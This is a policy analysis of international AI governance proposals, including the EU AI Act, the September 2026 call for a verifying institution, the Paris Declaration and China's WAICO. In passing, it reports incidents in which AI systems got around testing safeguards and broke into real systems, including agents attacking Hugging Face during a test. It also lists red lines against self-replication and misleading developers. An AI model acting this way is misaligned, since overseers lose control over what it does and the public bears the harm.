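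The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model's source code. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it taken off the European market. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

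On paper, the AI Office and its scientific advisers perform all five functions within the EU. The Office can fine companies, which an IAEA inspector cannot do. But it supervises companies, not states, and the AI Act does not cover military uses of AI. The Office had held its powers for only four months by December 2026, so there is little evidence of how it would act in a serious dispute with a developer.

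### Can European law govern AI elsewhere?

European officials expect the Act to matter beyond the EU because it covers any company that sells a model there, wherever the company is based. The EU has about 450 million people, and few developers want to lose that market. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be expensive, so a company may find it easier to follow the European rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". The EU's privacy law similarly influenced companies, as well as countries that passed laws like it.

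There is some evidence that this is happening with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the Act. South Korea has passed its own AI law with extra duties for very large models. But Meta refused to sign the EU's code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The EU Act still applies to companies that did not sign if they sell their models in Europe.

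António Costa, the president of the European Council, presented the EU's AI Act to the UN Security Council as a precedent. According to a UN transcript, he called it the world's first comprehensive framework for reliable AI and asked for "the same ambition at international level". He could have meant a treaty, common standards or an agency.

Regional law has a strong advantage over a UN inspectorate because it already exists. The EU did not need permission from the United States or China to pass its law, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto fines imposed under it.

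However, the Act's influence depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. A company can withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some new models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. A Chinese laboratory with no European customers has little reason to comply. The Act can also miss a model that a developer uses only for its own research, even though such a model could do harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI did not have to put a new product on the market for its agents to attack Hugging Face.

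Supporters of the Act can reply that the code of practice partly closes this gap, because its signatories promise to assess risks during development as well as after release. An international agency might also struggle to reach secret projects, at least until countries agreed to declare them. These are good reasons to pass European law first, but they don't show that European law is enough.

Europe's nuclear history suggests that the EU could combine regional law with an international inspectorate. Euratom, the European nuclear community founded alongside the EU's forerunner, has its own inspectors, who check civilian nuclear material in member states. The IAEA cooperates with them and carries out its own checks so that it can reach independent conclusions. The AI Office could likewise inspect companies in Europe while a global agency checked its work.

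### How delays affect the European model

The EU has postponed parts of the Act before they took effect. The code of practice came out in July 2025, about two months late, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply with other rules were delayed even longer. That summer dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of delays and simplifications.

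In 2026, the European Parliament and member states agreed to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The package also gives the AI Office more responsibility for AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

These changes weaken the case for the Act as an alternative to an agency less than they may appear to, because an AI agency would mainly deal with frontier models and the EU did not postpone its main duties for their developers. A simpler law may also be easier for companies to follow outside the EU.

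The damage to the EU's credibility is harder to dismiss. Other governments have less reason to copy a law that the EU is rewriting, and companies have learned that they can get a deadline moved. The United States was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules, and Trump had threatened tariffs on countries that kept such rules. But a global agency would face this pressure too. The United States would probably be a member, which would give it more ways to weaken the rules.

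### What Parliament and member states want

In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a summit where governments would agree on principles for controlling the development of powerful AI. The Parliament as a whole is not known to have endorsed a global agency.

National governments have been less consistent. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed strict legal duties for general-purpose models and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers. By September 2026 Germany, Ireland and Finland supported the call for global rules. At the Security Council that month, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged countries to write rules together within the UN framework and create a global governance mechanism. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, he also asked for stronger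 "safeguards", which the report rendered with the Chinese term for IAEA inspections. The wording may only be a translator's choice, since the French government is not otherwise known to have asked for nuclear-style inspectors.

### Where London and Brussels differ

The UK has more experience of testing frontier models, but the EU has more legal power over the companies that make them. Its AI Office can demand access from developers, which British officials can only request. The British government has threatened to legislate if companies are not transparent, but in November Burnham was still asking them to cooperate.

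| Function | British G20 plan, November 2026 | AI Act, within the EU | Von der Leyen's international requests, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Shared expertise from the AI Security Institute | AI Office and independent scientists | A panel like the IPCC |
| Standard-setting | Yes | Code of practice and technical standards | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes, by developers | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes |
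| Verification | Independent experts, with unclear powers | AI Office can evaluate models | – |
| Enforcement | – | Fines and restrictions on sale | – |

The UK and the EU also disagree about what AI rules are for. The UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on security and loss of control, while the EU's AI Act also covers discrimination, privacy and other rights. The United States and China would more readily accept a narrower agreement. The EU's broader approach addresses harms that people already experience, but it gives governments with different political values more to disagree about.

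The EU is a member of the G20, so it will have a say in the Manchester Compact. If the Compact produced a common set of tests, the AI Office could use them in its own investigations and fine a company that failed to reduce the risks they revealed. This would give British standards legal force in Europe, but the Office would still have no power over developers that did not sell there.

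## The states calling for an institution that can verify

While Britain was preparing its G20 plan, twenty other governments asked UN members to explore a stronger option: creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. Seven weeks later, France brought together a smaller group of governments and several leading AI companies behind the Paris Declaration, which contains more detailed promises but does not propose such an institution.

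### What the September call asks for

The leaders said they were acting because of recent incidents. AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace efforts to manage the risks. The leaders made three requests, each to a different audience:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
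- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

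The requests cover every function except enforcement, though they touch on scientific assessment only through access to expertise.

The first request has a gap because the leaders did not ask any government to pass a law requiring companies to test their models. Companies can promise to do so, but only a law can make testing mandatory for unwilling ones.

The third request is only to "explore" the idea, which a government could satisfy by commissioning a study and rejecting its conclusions. The leaders also set no deadline and did not say who should do the work. Even so, the request goes further than governments had gone before. In 2024 the Advisory Body found little support for an agency among member states. Twenty governments have now publicly asked for the idea to be examined, and the functions they describe overlap with those on the Advisory Body's list.

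Stubb himself seems to want more than a study. In *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, he does not use the word "explore" but urges UN members to act so that the world has international bodies with these functions.

The phrase about existing mechanisms could help the proposal by reassuring governments that do not want to pay for a large new organisation. It could mean starting with the Scientific Panel or the network of national AI safety institutes. But because building on existing mechanisms and exploring a new institution are separate tasks in the text, a government could do the first and argue that it had made the second unnecessary.

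"Enable verification" is also vague. An institution could enable verification by employing inspectors or by designing methods that states use to check each other. Only an institution of the first kind would closely resemble the IAEA.

In the English text, states would meet when AI's capabilities cross certain thresholds, because the technology had become more dangerous, even if nobody had broken a rule. A news agency summary in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, an article by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, instead describes an institution that would summon states that cross agreed limits. The leaders did not say who would set the thresholds or decide that AI had reached one.

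### Who signed and who did not

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. Finland's president and prime minister both did. The countries were:

- in Europe, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- in Africa, Kenya and South Africa
- in the Middle East, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
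- elsewhere in Asia, Kazakhstan and Singapore
- in North America and Oceania, Canada and Australia

The next day the Dutch government published a version of the call. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission as backers. Some reports give the number as 22, possibly because they count leaders. The call remains open to others.

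More than half of the countries on the original list are European, and none is in Latin America or South Asia. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states were on that list, so Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's signature does not show that the EU as a whole wants an institution. By signing, she did go further than in 2023, when her requests did not include international verification.

The United States and China did not sign. Stanciuc reported on 22 September that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed either. South Korea was absent from the launch list and is not known to have joined since.

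The signatures carry some political weight because most came from heads of state or government, but they aren't binding. A leader who signed could still vote against an agency or refuse to fund it.

### What survived in the Paris Declaration

French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November at which governments and companies agreed on a declaration, also known as the Paris Call. About 50 people took part, many by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments as signatories on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The version published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

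Both versions list Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups, among them Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China and the United States did not sign either, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting.

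Only five countries from the September launch also signed in Paris. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission were among those that did not. The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release | A common framework for evaluation, with no explicit duty to test before release |
| Independent evaluators | Enough access to assess risks | Developers support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
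| Standards | Governments and regional organisations coordinate them | Shared technical standards, and compliance with those that national authorities set or recognise |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | Rapid alerts between companies and governments, including about early signs of serious harm |
| Verification | A function of the proposed institution | An urgent priority, but nobody is responsible for it |
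| Institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories see value in exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when AI crosses them | – |
| Shutdown | – | Developers must be able to shut down models they control |

The Paris text is stronger than the September call in a few places. Developers promise to have shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use, so the promise covers tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

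The companies conceded much less on outside testing. They support it only where it is "appropriate", and promise only what is consistent with their "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already chooses its own evaluators could therefore continue to do so. The promise to comply with national safety standards has little force in the United States, where no regulator is responsible for frontier models.

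The Élysée and Dutch versions of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) mention verification only briefly, in a sentence about areas where participants want immediate results, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian version leaves the word out. Canada had already endorsed verification in September, so it may simply have published an earlier draft. No version describes how verification would work.

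In September leaders wanted to explore creating an institution, but in Paris they dropped that idea and were willing to explore only whether some form of cooperation on incidents would be useful. This cooperation could be little more than a shared contact list, and the signatories did not ask the UN to set it up.

### France as the convenor

France did not sign the September call at its launch, but it was involved in both efforts and had organised that month's Security Council meeting on AI. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Macron had discussed AI regulation with Canadian prime minister Mark Carney on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago near Newfoundland. Around the same time, Støre texted Carney to ask for his support, and Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would join.

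The French government has given no known explanation for not signing. It does not seem hostile to the call, since the Paris Declaration lists the call among the efforts that prepared the ground for cooperation. Macron may have wanted to keep his own meeting open to participants who would have stayed away from a campaign for a new institution. If so, Bessent's attendance and the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that he had some success.

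Macron summarised the Paris commitments as independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. France also has an industrial interest in moderate rules, as its resistance to strict European obligations in 2023 suggested. Its leading AI developer, Mistral, signed the declaration.

France's foreign minister had called in the Security Council in September for a global governance mechanism, so the government wants more than voluntary promises, at least in principle. But the text it negotiated as host is weaker than the one its neighbours signed. As hosts often must, Macron gave up most of the language about inspections to bring in the companies that an agency would inspect.

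### The case for starting without the largest powers

Most of the September signatories are middle powers, countries with some wealth and influence but no leading frontier developer. Their first argument for acting is that they will share the consequences of AI without controlling its development. Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digital minister, told NRK that there was no other solution when a few companies in a few countries were at the frontier of research. Støre told the *Wall Street Journal* that some leaders had to step forward, and contrasted this with what he saw as Trump's single-minded focus on beating China.

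Much of the early work also doesn't need American or Chinese permission. A group of governments can agree on incident classifications, train evaluators and draft rules for an institution. If a serious accident later changed minds in Washington or Beijing, they could join an existing plan, and governments wouldn't have to negotiate one during an emergency.

These countries also have some leverage. Von der Leyen's Commission can already fine developers and restrict their models in Europe if they break the AI Act. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Norway, Canada and the Emirates can offer energy and sites for data centres. In principle, a coalition could make access to its markets or equipment depend on accepting inspections.

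Middle powers have led treaty efforts before. In 1997 Canada and Norway helped bring about a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, Russia and China did not join. The legal trade in mines has since almost disappeared, so the treaty has also influenced countries outside it.

But the landmine treaty is an imperfect comparison. Countries that joined it gave up their own weapons, while most supporters of the September call have no frontier models to give up. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September call, withdrew from the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia, which is not a member. A government might similarly abandon limits on AI if it thought a rival outside the agreement was gaining a military advantage.

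It is therefore convincing that middle powers can prepare for inspections, but much less so that they can impose them. They can design an inspectorate and test it on their own developers, such as Cohere in Canada, but they can't make an American laboratory admit their inspectors unless it needs something from them. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) raised this doubt the day after the launch, and a later section examines it.

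### Do the texts have any force?

The September call has no timetable and does not use its signatories' leverage. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' appeals that week but thought the situation required practical measures. He wanted every country to license AI developers, make them liable for serious harm and exclude unsafe companies from its market. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement.

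Countries could adopt some of Aguirre's measures without waiting for the UN. Any country can restrict what companies sell within its borders, so his proposal to exclude companies from markets would give middle powers some of the leverage they are said to lack. But a small country acting alone would probably lose access to useful products before it changed a large company's behaviour. Exclusion would work better if many signatories did it together, which the September call does not commit them to do. A halt to self-improvement would be even harder to achieve, because the work happens inside companies in countries that have not signed.

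The French AI safety group CeSIA made a similar objection to the Paris text, saying it was too weak, Stanciuc reported. The signatories set no shared limits on risk, so a developer can test a model, publish alarming results and release it anyway without breaking its commitments.

When NRK asked Micaelsen what an appeal changes, he largely conceded that it changes little, but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had. This is a fair defence of making an appeal, but it doesn't explain why the appeal has no deadline. Vague wording may have helped Støre and Stubb gather 20 countries quickly, but they could, for example, have asked for a feasibility study within a year without committing anyone to accept inspections.

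Supporters can also point out that the companies made their promises in Paris only seven weeks after the September call. The call may have added to the pressure on them, although OpenAI and Anthropic already wanted common standards and incident reporting.

### Follow-up to December 2026

Canada has done the most to advance the idea. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits for AI, Zeff and colleagues report. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. If he has that model in mind, the body would rely on governments to review one another and would probably not inspect companies itself. That could make it weaker than the institution proposed in the September call, but easier to set up.

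Carney raised AI with Chinese president Xi Jinping on 17 November. They agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account included no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the next day, Carney called the absence of global governance an "enormous risk", as Euronews reported in *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). He suggested methods for monitoring AI and a way for countries to share lessons from incidents.

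Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Britain's signature in Paris is a small step towards doing so, although it commits the country to less than the September call would have.

On 3 December, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that a global AI safety board had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). By then, no signatory of the September call was known to have offered money or staff for an institution, or to have volunteered its own developers for a trial inspection.

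## China's official position and its experts' views

China did not sign the September call or the Paris Declaration, but it has supported UN discussions about an international AI institution since October 2023. In July 2026 it founded its own organisation in Shanghai. Chinese officials want international bodies to coordinate rules and spread access to AI. They have not asked for inspectors, but some of the country's best-known AI experts have called for international audits.

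### From the "runaway horse" to a UN institution

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, called AI a double-edged sword and said the world should keep it from becoming a "runaway horse". Zhang Weilan (2026) recalled the phrase in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, published before the Council's meeting three years later.

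The ambassador wanted the UN to coordinate work on common principles. He also wanted developers to test each AI system for as long as it is in use, and people to be able to stop it at critical moments. He didn't propose inspectors, though they could help with both. In the same speech he accused some developed countries of forming exclusive clubs to hold back other countries' technology.

Three months later President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is still China's basic text on the subject. China submitted it to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025 (China, 2025). The Initiative supports discussions within the UN framework on establishing an international institution to govern AI.

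China supported discussions about an institution, which is a weaker position than supporting the institution itself. It also did not specify what powers the institution should have, whereas the September 2026 call said that it should enable verification.

The rest of the Initiative suggests what China had in mind. It says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which is mainly a complaint about American export controls. It also calls for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and for testing them according to their level of risk, but does not say who should review them.

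China then concentrated on helping poorer countries use AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus, with more than 140 co-sponsors, according to a commentary in the state newspaper *Guangming Daily* (2026).

### China's position in September 2026

Fu Cong, the current ambassador, addressed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, Xinhua reported. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries.

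Fu asked governments to align their rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and wanted people to keep the final decision in military uses of AI. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), China said technology companies should submit to public regulation and oversight.

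"Public oversight" could include international inspectors, but it more naturally means national regulation. Neither account of the speech mentions inspections, a treaty or penalties.

Fu spent much of his time on technological competition. He said countries have the right to choose their own AI products, and that forcing them to take sides would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. In his view, this fragmentation is itself a security risk.

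Reuters had reported that two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, would brief the Council, and they might have added something more specific. But Xinhua named only Bengio and the heads of three American companies as invited speakers.

China had released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework nine days earlier. The framework is guidance for developers and regulators, not law. Its first version, from September 2024, repeated the Initiative's support for an international institution under the UN and favoured cooperation through the G20, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC and the BRICS group of emerging economies. Zhang Weilan reported that the third version updates the classification of AI risks and the recommended technical and governance measures. It is not known to propose international inspections. The day after its release, a foreign ministry spokesperson repeated that the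 UN should be the main channel.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He presented it alongside an action plan, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a thirteen-point road map that emphasises cooperation between many countries. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at the APEC summit that autumn. According to Fudan University, this was the first time he had formally put the idea to a multilateral summit.

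Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

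By November WAICO had 38 founding members. No G7 country is known to be among them, and China is the only known member with leading frontier developers. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the September call, so joining the Chinese organisation does not stop a government from supporting verification elsewhere.

WAICO was not yet fully operational as of its latest public updates. Xinhua reported that China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, which made China the first member to ratify it. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said it was still working to get the organisation running. No other member is known to have ratified the agreement by early December.

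The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter but does not place it within the UN. Any country can join. WAICO's councils can admit observers and set up working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

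WAICO has three priorities. Xinhua describes the first as training, joint research and technical cooperation that give developing countries better access to AI. The second is matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and the third is supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards, make AI systems compatible and support open-source development.

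The table compares China's 2023 Initiative, Fu's speech and WAICO on the five functions. A dash means the function is not among the known proposals or tasks.

| Function | Initiative, October 2023 | Fu Cong, September 2026 | WAICO, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | – | – | Joint research, but no known role in assessing frontier risks |
| Standard-setting | Yes, by consensus | Yes, through aligned rules and standards | Yes, by harmonising technical standards |
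| Incident reporting | – | Perhaps, as part of emergency response | – |
| Verification | Systems should be open to review, but no reviewer is named | Public oversight of companies, probably by governments | – |
| Enforcement | – | – | – |

WAICO is not an IAEA-style agency. Its main job, sharing technology, is not among the five functions. That job resembles the half of the IAEA's work that developing countries wanted in the 1950s, but WAICO does not have the inspections that came with it.

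The councils can create working groups, one of which could eventually take on safety testing. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog suggests a more ambitious route, in which countries would first agree on a framework convention and then add protocols with stricter duties, as they did for climate change. The author wants a treaty-based WAICO with authority to harmonise safety standards and carry out monitoring, and cites IAEA inspections as a model. China has not adopted this plan.

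### Why China might want an institution without inspectors

China has not publicly ruled out international inspections of AI developers. The evidence that it would resist them is indirect. Its officials emphasise sovereignty, and it founded an organisation without inspectors despite having considerable freedom over the design. But a government in its position has serious reasons to want a UN institution and still be wary of inspections.

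The UN gives every country a seat and China a veto in the Security Council. In a coalition led by Washington, China might have to accept rules it did not help write. China can therefore support the UN as a forum for setting rules while insisting that enforcement be left to each government. Russia, another WAICO member, took this position openly in September 2026. According to Xinhua, its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that states should decide at national level how people control AI, and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus.

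Since August 2023, China has also required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government may therefore see less need for foreigners to examine Chinese developers. But these rules mainly cover services for the Chinese public, and officials use them partly to control political content. Foreign governments would be more concerned about what unreleased models could do outside China.

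The strongest argument against China joining such an agency is that it could benefit the United States at China's expense. The United States has far more computing power and has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, so stopping both countries at their current level would preserve the American lead. If inspectors asked Chinese laboratories to declare their chips, the declarations could also help Washington find chips that had reached China in breach of US export controls, and so slow China down further.

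China's history with the nuclear treaties gives this argument some weight. China condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as discriminatory for more than two decades and joined only in 1992, as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Developing countries make a similar complaint about access to AI.

Chinese officials also see open models as a fairer way to reduce risk, partly because countries that can't afford to train their own models can adapt open ones. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres praised China's open models and called open source essential for making AI accessible, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

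These arguments justify demanding fair terms but not refusing all inspections. An agreement could, for example, forbid governments from using inspection data to enforce export controls, or offer China better access to chips in exchange for inspections. The original IAEA bargain also exchanged technology for inspections. Open models can't fully replace inspections, because a published model doesn't reveal what a company is training or using in secret.

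China has accepted intrusive inspections when it approved of the terms. In 2002 it became the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, although its version is narrower than the one for states without nuclear weapons. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical sites hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention. China also supports negotiating a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which would fit Amodei's proposal for a narrow and verifiable ban.

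In July 2021, however, China rejected a World Health Organization plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan as part of a second study of the origins of COVID-19, calling the plan disrespectful of science. The chemical inspections follow a treaty that also binds China's rivals, whereas the WHO plan singled out China and could have assigned blame. China would therefore be more likely to accept an AI agency that imposed equal duties on American and Chinese laboratories than an investigation that began after a Chinese accident.

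### Does WAICO mainly serve Chinese influence?

Critics of WAICO can point out that China proposed the organisation, hosts it and was the first to ratify it. The Greek international law professor Magliveras (2026) sees WAICO as part of China's contest with the United States over who sets the world's norms for AI, and compares their rivalry to the Cold War.

China has practical reasons to want this influence. Harmonised standards make it easier for a country to buy more technology from the same supplier, and training courses familiarise officials with the products used to teach them. Xi announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Caixin Global reports that China will also set up AI cooperation centres with regional blocs and provide an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. Governments that depend on this help may hesitate to criticise Chinese developers.

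A second complaint is that WAICO lets China appear to lead on AI governance without accepting checks on its own laboratories. In explaining the agreement, Xinhua reported that joining would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That wording allows for necessary constraints, but China hasn't said what those might be.

WAICO is also hard to reconcile with China's claim that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape global technology governance outside the UN system. In 2023, China supported discussing an institution within the UN.

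Beijing replies that WAICO supports the UN and is open to everyone. *Guangming Daily* says China is building a platform while some countries put up "digital high walls" and form small technological circles. Officials also stress that members can still work with anyone else. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

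Guterres's presence helps China argue that it is not competing with the UN, but the open membership is a better argument. For instance, Britain or Canada could apply to join and propose a working group on incident reports, which China would then have to accept or reject.

The complaint about influence is probably correct, but it is not a strong objection on its own, because Washington also promotes its AI exports and standards, and poorer countries may benefit from the competition. The second complaint is more serious, because WAICO's training and technology, however useful, will not show another government whether a Chinese developer has trained a dangerous model.

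Like the UN's Panel and Dialogue, WAICO could give governments an excuse to put off creating a stronger institution. But two months after the signing, Fu was still asking for a global framework through the UN, so China does not seem to consider the matter settled.

### The experts and their standing

Chinese academics and former officials have joined several international calls for AI controls. Some have close links to the government, but none of those described here speaks for it.

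**Zeng Yi** is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction and suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. He later served on the UN Advisory Body.

**Xue Lan**, a dean at Tsinghua University, chairs a committee of experts that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. This gives him a more direct role in policy than most academics have, but ministries decide whether to take the committee's advice.

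**Fu Ying**, the founding chair of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, knows how Chinese diplomats think because she was a vice foreign minister, but she has retired from the ministry. At the Paris summit in February 2025, she regretted that relations between China and the United States were getting worse just as AI was advancing, and defended open-source AI as easier to check for problems. After the WAICO signing, the centre recorded a podcast on whether the organisation offered China and the United States a way to engage with each other.

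Some of these experts also helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) say its main role is to represent China in international discussions. It could help foreign experts and Chinese laboratories agree on tests, but unlike a regulator, it can't order a company to take part.

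### Calls for international audits

The most ambitious proposals with Chinese support come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023. Participants attend in a personal capacity.

Fu, Xue and Zeng all signed the statement from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing. So did Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of computer science's Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu. The signatories proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

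- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks on its own
- persistently mislead its developers or regulators about its abilities or behaviour

Under their proposal, governments would require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. An international audit would check whether each country's rules met global standards, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. The signatories also wanted international institutions that could enforce the red lines.

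This proposal covers standard-setting, verification and some enforcement. Its audits, like ICAO's, would mainly examine governments' rules, so China might find them easier to accept than inspections of its laboratories. The threat of losing market access would be harder for China to accept, because it resembles the economic pressure that Beijing already opposes.

The next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced a more detailed plan. Its participants, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, proposed an international body that would bring together national AI safety authorities. It would ensure that countries adopted minimum measures such as registering models and setting "tripwires", which are warning signs that trigger a response. Over time it could also set standards for verifying that countries were following their own rules.

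In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai and called for specific, verifiable red lines and a body to coordinate them. Li proposed WAICO there the same week. Li and the scientists both wanted international cooperation, but the government's proposal did not include the verification the scientists had requested.

Xue, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had also co-written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper called for regulators to make frontier developers give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. IAEA-style inspectors would need similar access, although the paper assigned oversight to national regulators.

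### Chinese views of the nuclear comparison

The Beijing signatories argued that humanity needed to coordinate again, as scientists and governments had during the Cold War to help avert a nuclear catastrophe. They used the comparison to support dialogue between rivals and did not propose copying the IAEA.

In his academic work, Xue describes international AI governance as a "regime complex", in which many institutions overlap and none has clear authority over the others. This could justify a new agency to bring order to the system, but it also suggests that a single agency modelled on the IAEA would struggle to cover everything that AI affects.

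Other Chinese commentators prefer practical cooperation. Chen Jing, of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends, suggested that China and Western countries could help build shared systems under the UN for reporting software vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, Zhang Weilan reported. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that AI's risks required joint oversight by countries around the world, but did not describe how it would work. Both spoke to Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so their remarks are better evidence of which ideas officials tolerate than of the range of opinion among Chinese researchers.

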